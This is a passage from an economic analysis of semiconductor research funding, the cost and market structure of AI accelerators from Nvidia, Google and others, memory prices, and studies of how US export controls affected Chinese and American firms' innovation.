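The roadmap also lost its sponsors. SRC and SEMATECH last supported the 2013 edition. In February 2016, the *Nature* article *The chips are down for Moore's law* reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The last edition sponsored by the American trade association came out that July. By then, the roadmap covered three directions: smaller transistors, chips with added functions such as sensors, and possible replacements for CMOS. The engineering society IEEE has continued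 the work under a new name.

Finding a replacement for CMOS was a natural subject for joint research because no company knew which approach would work. In 2005, six American chipmakers started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to demonstrate a new kind of switch by about 2020. Its budget, including public money, was about $20 million a year, a tenth of SEMATECH's. By 2017, two of the six companies had left and nobody had found a replacement. More money might not have changed this, because researchers could hardly compare the candidates. The roadmap had listed over 20 of them since 2001, and many had no working prototype.

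The falling number of manufacturers and the growing variety of chips explain the decline after 2000 better than they explain the earlier decline. SRC's full membership had been falling since the early 1990s, when the industry still had many leading-edge manufacturers and one dominant kind of transistor. By then, American firms had recovered from the Japanese challenge that first united them, and most of the new fabless companies did little long-term research. Chipmakers spent a larger percentage of their sales on research in the 2000s than in earlier decades, but they shared less of it.

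### Three customers and one supplier

A few large companies can still pay for research together, as they did with EUV lithography. Several consortia worked on it in the early 2000s. When Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought stakes in ASML in 2012, they concentrated their efforts on one supplier. All three wanted its EUV machines because, without them, chipmakers had to print the finest layers in several passes, which made each new node more complicated and expensive.

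Intel and Samsung helped to pay for EUV but withdrew from a separate project on larger wafers. Both projects had few sponsors, so the number of sponsors can't explain their different outcomes. EUV probably succeeded because its sponsors shared a more pressing need and one company could build the machine they wanted.

Investing in a supplier also shares less knowledge than a consortium does. ASML can sell its machines to many chipmakers, but the knowledge of how to build them stays largely with ASML and its suppliers. The universities that worked on copper for SEMATECH published their results, so both chipmakers and equipment makers could use them. The investment in ASML still helped every company that designs chips for the newest nodes, including Nvidia and Google.

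### The national centre that closed

The United States later tried to revive shared research with public money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit organisation that was to run a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Department of Commerce planned to spread Natcast's funding over ten years, at about $740 million a year, compared with $200 million a year for SEMATECH (not adjusted for inflation). About 200 companies and academic institutions registered as members. Natcast committed $825 million to a laboratory in New York where members could do research with EUV equipment.

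In August 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) declared its agreement with Natcast void, saying the previous administration had set up the organisation illegally. Natcast laid off its staff and closed the next month. In December, the department also cancelled a $285 million award to SRC for an institute that would use computer simulations to improve chip factories. The institute, which more than 100 companies and academic institutions had joined, closed in February 2026, and SRC laid off over two-thirds of its employees.

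*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has cancelled $7.8 billion of awards and spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion. Because the government withdrew, the closures don't show that chipmakers had lost interest in shared research. But the number of members doesn't show how much they would have paid for it, since most of the money was public.

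The department issued a new charter for the national centre in April 2026 and plans to run it directly. A month later, the department had not yet involved the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, although the law requires it to work with all three. Since September 2025, it has awarded $900 million of the research money to three companies in return for shares. One, xLight, is to receive $150 million to develop a new light source for EUV machines. American public money for EUV is therefore going to one company's technology instead of a laboratory that many companies could use.

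Advanced packaging may now be a more promising subject for joint research, because accelerators with very different designs all need it. In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University to develop new packaging methods. By July 2026, it had terminated one award and was still deciding whether to change or cancel the other two.

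## AI chips since 2016: more designs, more suppliers and the cost of computation

As chips grew more varied, companies had less research in common. Variety also divides the sales that fund each design's improvement. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this could slow computing as a whole. They were writing about universal processors, such as Intel's PC chips, which can run any program. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in about ten years. When users switch to specialised chips, there is less money to improve universal processors, so these improve more slowly and the remaining users have more reason to switch.

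AI accelerators are specialised chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, could do 3,584 at a time. An Intel server processor of the time could do 28, though at nearly three times the clock speed. Neural networks need huge numbers of calculations that don't depend on one another, so they gain far more from an accelerator than most software does.

Thompson and Spanuth were also concerned that the fixed costs of leading-edge manufacturing were rising 13 percent a year while chip sales were rising only 5 percent. If those rates had continued, the industry would have had room for only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They used this projection to show that the trend couldn't last, and three manufacturers remain in late 2026. They also expected specialised chips to use mainly older, cheaper process nodes. However, accelerators need some of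 the newest nodes, so users who left universal processors still help pay for smaller transistors.

### When a specialised chip pays

A specialised chip sells in smaller numbers than a universal one, so each copy has to cover more of the design cost. For the same money, a buyer could get several universal processors one after another, each better than the last. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the specialised chip is the better choice when:

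speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Here r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement rate of universal processors. T is how many years of universal processors the buyer could get for the price of one specialised chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of those processors over the T years, compared with the speed of the first. T depends on how many specialised chips the designer makes:

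T = 2 × (1 + $30 million ÷ ($50 × number of chips))

The $30 million is the cost of designing a chip for an older process node, and the $50 is the cost of making one chip of either type. The 2 comes from assuming that people replace a universal processor every four years and that half of its price covers fixed costs.

If a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, the design adds about $180 to the cost of each, and the period of comparison, T, is about nine years. Universal processors that improve by 48 percent a year are on average ten times as fast over that period as the first one, so the specialised chip must be ten times as fast as the first universal processor to break even.

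| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if universal processors improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Slower progress in universal processors clearly makes specialising more attractive, but the exact number of chips needed to justify it is doubtful. The 15,000-chip figure implies keeping a processor for 82 years (T), which nobody does. The assumed improvement rate of 8 percent a year comes from American price statistics, while universal processors improved by 22 percent a year after 2005 on a standard speed test. At 22 percent, specialising for a tenfold speed-up would take about 74,000 chips to be worthwhile, instead of 27,000.

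The model also fits a PC better than a data centre, which can buy many universal processors at once and divide the work among them. For a data centre, a specialised chip that is ten times as fast is worth buying if it costs less than ten universal processors. With the same inputs, the chip's cost falls to that level at a volume of about 32,000, however quickly universal processors improve. Volume therefore matters more to a cloud company than slow progress in universal processors. Google began designing its TPU after estimating in 2013 that three minutes of voice search a day by each user would force it to double its data-centre capacity.

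Modern accelerators cost much more than $30 million to design, but a few companies need enormous numbers of them. Even a $1 billion design would add only $1,000 to the cost of each chip for a company that made a million of them. Nvidia's gross profit on each B200 chip is more than $20,000, according to Epoch AI's estimates of the chip's price and production cost.

### Fast and slow lanes within AI

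Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to divide into a "fast lane" of applications with specialised chips and a "slow lane" of applications that must use universal processors. An application ends up in the slow lane if specialised hardware hardly speeds it up, if too few chips would sell, or if its many small users can't combine their orders. The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out that cloud companies can solve the last problem by paying for a chip and renting it out.

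Large language models gain more from new AI chips than some other AI does, because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, compared Nvidia's A100 of 2020 with its V100 of 2017. The A100 trained the language model BERT 2.1 times as fast, but a recommendation model only 1.2 times as fast, because much of the recommendation model's running time was spent on steps that more arithmetic units don't speed up.

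*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips. Performance on the 64-bit numbers that scientific computing uses for highly accurate calculations peaked with the H100 in 2022, then fell as Nvidia gave priority to the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit work. Having a second designer therefore meant that scientific users could still buy fast 64-bit chips, a benefit that measures of AI performance don't capture.

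### How quickly computation has become cheaper

The seventeenfold rise in computation per dollar from Nvidia's P100 to its H100 equals about 60 percent a year, but roughly half of the rise appears to come from a change of number format. Epoch AI doesn't give the formats behind the seventeenfold figure, but comparing the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers with the P100's on 16-bit numbers would produce it. Epoch AI's more recent data, which adjust for the format, imply that the H100 is about 52 times as fast as the P100 at six times the price. That is about nine times as much computation per dollar, an improvement of about 43 percent a year.

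Other estimates also depend heavily on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to the launch prices and peak speeds of all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) did the same for the data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware database and found that the cost of a given speed at 16 bits falls by 30 percent a year, so a dollar buys 43 percent more computation each year. Epoch AI's newest trend instead covers the chips that companies bought, weighted by spending on each.

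| Chips compared | Number format | Yearly growth in computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) and H100 (2022) | Mixed | 60% |
| P100 (2016) and H100 (2022) | Adjusted | 43% |
| All Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| All Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's database | 16-bit | 43% |
| Data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's database | Lowest each chip supports | 69% |
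| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted | 49% |

Excluding the gains from lower precision, most estimates of growth in computation per dollar are 40 to 50 percent a year, which means doubling about every two years. These studies share much of their price data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also uses a 30 percent yearly fall in cost, but takes that figure from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The growth rates that include lower precision are unlikely to last, because AI developers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones and have little room to go further.

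Nvidia's GPUs have improved almost as fast as universal processors did when they were improving fastest. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, that rate of progress should discourage specialisation. Cloud companies have designed their own chips anyway, because they need so many and because Nvidia's prices are high relative to its manufacturing costs.

Epoch AI's data on chips sold through 2025 show how much a chip's price matters. The figures below are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of about $26,000.

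| Chip | Designer | Computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 |

Google's and Amazon's large apparent lead rests on prices that aren't comparable with Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while its Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. A B200, the GPU inside a GB200 system, costs about $6,400 to make and sells for about $37,000 in that system. At production cost, the GB200 would score about 10. The TPU's advantage over Nvidia's chips therefore seems to come more from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin than from a better design.

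The GB300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual two, so adjusting its score for the number format doesn't remove the whole advantage of using 4 bits. On 8-bit work, it would score only about 1.5, less than the older GB200.

More designs have done little directly to raise the average amount of computation that a dollar buys. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, that amount rose about 2.5-fold across all AI chips and about 2.8-fold across Nvidia's main ones. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, roughly doubled the average within a year. At the end of 2025, other designers' chips made the average about 9 percent higher than it would have been with Nvidia's alone. Any large effect that rivals have had on progress must therefore have come through their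 influence on Nvidia.

Smaller transistors explain only part of this progress. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a chip from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times, while Moore's law would suggest eight times. The newer process allows about 14 times as much arithmetic, but the article's model assumes that memory gets no faster. Better designs can therefore contribute a great deal, and design is the step where the number of firms is growing. The article also puts chip development time at about 18 months, short enough for a new designer to respond to a change in the market.

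Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar, which is how fast a chip can move data to and from memory relative to its price, grew by only about 8 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in nine years. AI work limited by memory bandwidth has therefore become cheaper far more slowly than arithmetic has.

### More designers, but little change in shares

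At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity and Google's TPUs just under a fifth. AMD, Amazon and Huawei provided most of the rest. If Nvidia had 65 percent, Google had 18 percent and the other three split the remainder equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration would be about 4,650, the same as for a market with 2.2 firms of equal size.

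In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share appears to fall from 100 percent in early 2022. Part of this fall is an artefact, because Epoch AI counts TPUs only from 2023, although Google had used them since 2016. The data also omit the chips Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, though Epoch AI considers the number of these chips small.

Quarterly sales are a better guide to recent changes. Judging by Epoch AI's sales figures, Nvidia supplied between 65 and 73 percent of new capacity in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, with no downward trend. Its share of spending was higher, about 80 percent in the last quarter of 2025, because Google and Amazon pay less for each unit of computation. An HHI based on spending would therefore be at least 6,400.

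Many buyers also have fewer options than these shares suggest. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, most of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other large American cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Google offered TPUs to cloud customers from 2018 but used most of them itself.

This began to change in 2025. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes a deal for the AI company Anthropic to use a million TPUs. Anthropic was to buy 400,000 in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for an estimated $42 billion. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, sells data on the chip industry. The firm estimates that owning and running a TPU v7 costs Google about 44 percent less than a GB200, for about 10 percent less peak performance. An outside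 customer could still save up to 30 percent after paying Google's margin.

### Prices, margins and release dates

The most direct evidence that competition affects Nvidia's prices is its deal with OpenAI, which hadn't yet used any of Google's TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI rather than cut its prices, which Patel and colleagues interpret as a way to give a discount without reducing its reported profit margin. This is close to what the theory of credible entry predicts, since Nvidia responded before Google had sold OpenAI any chips.

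Nvidia's investment in a customer is a true discount only if Nvidia pays more for the shares than other investors would. If a customer buys $10 billion of chips and Nvidia invests $3 billion in the customer, the customer needs 30 percent less cash, but Nvidia owns $3 billion of shares. Critics instead say that Nvidia is using such deals to finance its own sales. Nvidia's holdings in other companies had reached $109.7 billion by October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many of the investments were a response to rival chips.

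Some of Nvidia's investments may also keep rivals out. Patel and colleagues say that rental companies part-owned by Nvidia, such as CoreWeave, have a strong incentive not to install TPUs or AMD chips. The effect could resemble that of Intel's alleged exclusion of AMD.

List prices and margins show little sign of competition. NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 74.6 percent for the quarter to October 2024. Two years later it was 74.8 percent, even though Google had started selling TPUs to outside customers in the meantime. However, Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to about $26,000 in 2025. The fall has at least three possible causes: AMD had brought out a competing chip, the shortage of 2023 had eased, and Nvidia was about to replace the H100.

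AMD's gains in advertised speed make the steady margin more surprising. In 2017, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as fast as AMD's on 16-bit numbers, but by 2025 AMD's was 12 percent faster, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Chips rarely reach their advertised speed, though. In tests designed to get the most out of each chip, Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80 percent of its advertised speed and Blackwell over 70 percent, while AMD's MI300 series reached 50 to 70 percent.

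Nvidia's release dates show no obvious response either. Its main data-centre generations appeared in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and Rubin followed in 2026. Nvidia now sells improved versions between generations, such as the B300 of 2025, but it also did this with the V100S in 2019.

Google's TPU may have influenced the design of Nvidia's chips. In 2017, the year after Google put the TPU into production, Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step. Together with direct support for 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia had added a year earlier, they raised performance on those numbers roughly tenfold. The timing is consistent with a response to Google, but with a development time of about 18 months, Nvidia may well have started before it knew much about the TPU. AMD added similar circuits in 2020 and Intel in 2022, so every large GPU designer had them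 within five years.

### The cost of incompatible software

A cheaper chip saves a customer money only if the customer's software runs well on it. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that rewriting a program for a specialised chip costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a 100,000-line program. This cost also discourages a company that has adapted its software to TPUs from going back to Nvidia.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the cost of running Qwen3.5, an openly available language model, on Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit numbers. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on the TPU, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. The B300's higher cost is consistent with its poor value for 8-bit work.

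Nvidia's chips were still cheaper for customers willing to accept slightly worse answers from 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v7 has no circuits for. Nvidia's largest systems can also split the stages of answering a request among different groups of chips, a technique the public TPU software didn't yet fully support. With it, the GB300 delivered about 30 percent more output per dollar at medium response times.

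Preparing this one model for the TPU took hundreds of hours of engineering, much of it by Google's own staff. If a customer needed 1,000 hours at $200 an hour, it would recover the $200,000 after moving about $1.1 million worth of B200 computing to TPUs. Such a move is trivial for Anthropic, which employs former Google engineers who know the TPU well, but prohibitive for a small company. Incompatible designs therefore help large buyers most, much as Thompson and Spanuth expected of specialised chips in general.

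Better shared software could extend the saving to smaller customers. Most AI developers write programs in PyTorch, a free set of programming tools. Google's earlier software translated PyTorch programs into a different system before running them on a TPU, which caused many problems. Its replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch use a TPU directly, and Google planned to publish it in October 2026. Engineers will still have to tune the most demanding calculations for each type of chip.

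A model's design can also favour one chip. Dylan Patel said in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped parts of its language model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that TPUs struggle to run it. As developers do more of this, each chip runs the models designed for it better, but those improvements are less useful on other chips. Nvidia benefits most, because a developer who can support only one chip design will usually choose the one with the most users.

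### Expensive memory from three suppliers

Designers can avoid Nvidia's margin by making their own chips, but they all need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM generally cost $10 to $20 a gigabyte for chips up to 2025. At $15, the 288 gigabytes in a GB300's GPU cost about $4,300. If the price of HBM doubled, the GPU would cost about $4,300 more to make, which is about 10 percent of its selling price of roughly $43,000. To keep a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would have to raise the GPU's price by four times the extra cost, or about $17,000.

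Memory became much more expensive in 2026. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions" in August and expected further increases in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). She said Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent around the end of the year and recover only slightly the next year. Nvidia's competitors have not visibly caused a fall this large.

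Nvidia has passed part of the cost on to customers. It told some large customers that servers would cost over 15 percent more, after an increase in July, according to industry reports cited in *Nvidia varnar* (2026), an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. If prices rise by 15 percent while the margin falls from 75 to 71.5 percent, the cost of making each product rises by about 31 percent. For buyers, a 15 percent price increase cancels four or five months of the usual improvement in computation per dollar.

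These price rises don't prove that having only three suppliers raises prices. HBM supply became less concentrated in the year to mid-2026, yet prices rose. New factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand would have raised prices even with ten suppliers. Concentration could still matter if three manufacturers add capacity more cautiously than ten would, but separating that effect from the surge in demand would require evidence on their investment decisions.

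Nvidia has responded by ordering further ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Such contracts make it safer for memory companies to build factories, which is the kind of protection for investment that Schumpeter favoured. They may also leave less memory for smaller designers that can't commit as much money. A shortage at a concentrated step of the supply chain could therefore protect the largest firm at the next step.

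### What booming demand hides

Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and demand was still "far exceeding supply", Kress said in NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. In a shortage, a rival can sell many chips without affecting Nvidia's prices. Suppose customers want 15 million chips at Nvidia's current price and Nvidia can supply only 10 million. If rivals sell 2 million, customers still want 13 million from Nvidia, so it has no reason to cut its price. Rivals would have to sell more than 5 million before Nvidia had trouble selling everything it made. Its steady margin is therefore weak evidence that competition has no effect, because the effect could appear as soon as supply catches up with demand.

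Demand also encourages companies to design new chips. The more chips a cloud company needs, the more easily it can recover the cost of a design, and Nvidia's high margin increases what the company saves by using its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Revenue from the same demand funds Nvidia's research. Nvidia's quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57 percent in a year to $9.2 billion. New designs and faster improvement would therefore tend to appear together even if neither caused the other.

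Thompson and Spanuth's warning about lost sales hasn't come true for accelerators so far. Google and Amazon have moved a large amount of work to their own chips, but the market has grown so quickly that Nvidia has more money for research than ever. The warning would become more relevant if growth stopped, because each designer would then have to pay for its next chip from a fixed or shrinking share of sales while its software costs stayed much the same.

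A fairer test would compare what different customers pay at the same time, since a shortage affects them all. If customers who can use TPUs get better terms from Nvidia than equally large customers who can't, the difference measures the value of having an alternative. The reported 30 percent saving at OpenAI may reflect such a difference, but OpenAI is also one of Nvidia's largest customers and might have got good terms without the TPU.

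## Export controls as natural experiments

Export controls can serve as natural experiments on national fragmentation because they cut some firms off from foreign suppliers or customers on a known date, while similar firms keep their access. Suppose research spending rises from 100 to 150 at the firms that lose access and from 100 to 120 at those that keep it. The increase of 20 in the second group is an estimate of how much spending would have risen without the controls, so the estimated effect of the controls is the remaining 30.

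The method assumes that the restricted firms and the comparison firms would have developed alike without the export control. This is doubtful when a government picks its targets for their technical strength. The control may also affect the comparison firms. If they win customers from the restricted firms, the gap between the groups overstates the loss to the country as a whole.

### American controls, 2007 to 2026

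In June 2007, the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Later controls often targeted companies instead. The department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department added Huawei in May 2019. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that over 1,300 Chinese firms have been added since 2013.

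In August 2022, the department restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips to China. In October it extended the rules to other advanced chips, the machines that make them, and Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026, *Throwing sand in the chips*). It tightened these rules in late 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

The United States then loosened its policy for a time. In January 2026, the department began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip of the older Hopper generation, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. By May, the department had approved 879,868 chips of this class from Nvidia and AMD, about a quarter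 of what the two companies had asked for, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Many never arrived because China's government was restricting imports to help domestic chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

On November 16, 2026, the department issued a rule restricting a common way around the controls, renting chips in another country. Exporters need a licence if a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies remote use of more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A day later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

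The recent export controls make a poor natural experiment because the US and Chinese governments both restrict the trade and Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad. The more careful studies of how export controls affect research use earlier controls.

### Firms that lost a supplier

The 2007 rule is useful as a natural experiment because the government's draft covered 77 products, 18 of which were dropped after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

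The restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, relative to the comparison firms. Their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost American supply. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, even though their sales fell by 3.4 percent. The rise in patenting lasted until the data end in 2013 and extended well beyond the restricted technologies, which suggests that many firms changed their own products instead of just copying the missing part.

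Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications in those technologies rose by 361 percent, but from almost nothing. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records. A firm that became a supplier only because it had learned to make a restricted product would be counted as having been one all along, which would exaggerate the effect.

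Neither of the two main results is statistically significant in every check. When Liu and colleagues paired each restricted firm with a closely similar one, the rise in patents remained significant but the rise in research spending did not. In a smaller sample of firms with complete records, the rise in total patents was no longer significant, while the rise in research spending was significant in one of two versions. The estimates were all positive, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

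### Firms that lost a partner

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for firms on the Entity List. They identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent when weighted by citations.

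Most of the average decline of 9.9 percent came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After the listing, these firms named fewer American inventors on their patents and filed fewer patents. Firms without American partners filed more than before, but those already patenting regularly showed no such increase. The strongest tenth of patent holders in each industry had smaller declines than the rest, as did firms in sectors where China was already close to the American level.

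The harm spread to firms not on the list. Chinese firms in the same technical fields also filed somewhat fewer patents. American firms in those fields showed no overall change, but those with Chinese research partners filed fewer. An earlier version, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), reported that sanctioned firms had replaced some American partners with inventors from Japan, South Korea and other rich Asian economies, but the revised version finds little sign of this.

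### Do the two studies conflict?

The two groups of economists studied quite different events:

| | 2007 rule (Liu and colleagues) | Entity List (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What firms lost | 59 American products, if military use was likely | Most American technology, unless the seller had a licence |
| Firms affected | Importers of those products | Named firms, many with large patent portfolios |
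| Years of data | 2000–2013 | 2006–2021 |
| Patents counted | Inventions and utility models | Inventions only |
| Change in patents | +41.3% | −9.9% |

Neither study is specifically about chips. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest categories under the 2007 rule, and many of the Entity List firms worked in communications and measurement.

The difference in the patents they counted probably matters little, because Liu and colleagues found that granted invention patents also rose after 2007. Chinese examiners check these more strictly than utility models, a lesser kind of patent that firms can easily file more of.

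What the firms lost seems more important. An importer that can't buy a part has a reason to develop a substitute, and it still has its own engineers and foreign contacts. A listed firm that loses an American research partner also loses know-how that is hard to get from documents. The increase that Cao and colleagues found at firms without American partners fits this explanation, because those firms were in a similar position to the importers of 2007.

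Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies in which firms on the Entity List increased their patenting, their innovation performance or their research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue. Albertson and colleagues found that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent and its workforce by 33 percent, though it rarely put the firm out of business. A firm that lost that much revenue but kept its research budget unchanged would see its research intensity rise to 2.4 times its previous level. Lost revenue doesn't inflate patent counts in this way, so part of the disagreement between the studies is real.

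The evidence is more consistent for firms further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields use, and Liu and colleagues found a similar rise among domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers that once had to compete with American machines now have customers who can't buy those machines. SiCarrier, an equipment maker funded by Huawei, for example, has been helping a Shanghai factory develop a 7 nm process, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026).

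### More patents, lower profits

Patent counts don't show whether the inventions were worth their cost, so *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) uses patent citations and company accounts. It measures how readily each country's patents cite the other's, compared with their own. If Chinese patents cite American ones 60 percent as readily as Chinese ones, and American patents cite Chinese ones 20 percent as readily as American ones, the average of 40 percent shows how integrated the two countries' research is. The gap between the two figures shows which country depends more on the other.

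By this measure, American and Chinese technology became steadily more integrated between 2000 and 2021, and China's dependence peaked around 2009. In fields where the two countries' technology was more separate, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. American firms hardly differed between more and less separate fields. Han and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to firms reinventing what already exists elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, since a field may be separate for reasons that also make it unprofitable.

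The benefit of separation may also be temporary. In an earlier draft, Han, Jiang and Mei (2022) found that China tended to depend more on American technology in a field two years after that field became more separate. They suggested that Chinese firms fall behind when a new wave of technology arrives from abroad, and then have to import it.

Han and colleagues also studied the Entity List and found that sanctioned firms and their customers became less profitable and less inventive, while firms upstream became more productive and did more original research. In the 2022 draft, the market value of firms in sanctioned sectors still rose, probably because the Chinese government had intervened to support them. Any estimate of a sanction's effect on research therefore includes the effect of that support, which could be large for chips.

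### The American side

Controls also take customers away from American suppliers, which could leave them with less money for research, as some simulations predict. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, looked for this effect in the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. It grouped the companies by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each control.

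| Control | Rise in research spending, affected companies | Rise in research spending, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Controls of October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The AI boom probably explains the gap after 2022. The controls targeted advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, so the affected companies were the ones whose other customers were about to spend enormous sums. Without the controls, their research spending might have risen by 80 percent instead of 68, and this comparison could not have detected the difference. The comparison also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out.

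The 2019 comparison is better evidence, because Huawei bought many kinds of chip and the AI boom had not begun. Affected and unaffected companies raised their research spending equally, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. Losing one large customer did not visibly hurt research, but most of these companies could still sell to the rest of China.

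Suppliers outside the chip industry seem to have fared worse. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examines American companies in all industries whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to CSIS's summary, the suppliers' share prices, bank loans, profits and employment all fell. These declines don't necessarily mean less research, since a company can protect its research budget in a bad year. But Bonnet and colleagues cite a study by Anwar and co-authors in which American suppliers of restricted products also innovated less. The strong results at chip companies after 2022 may therefore reflect AI demand more than the effect of export controls.

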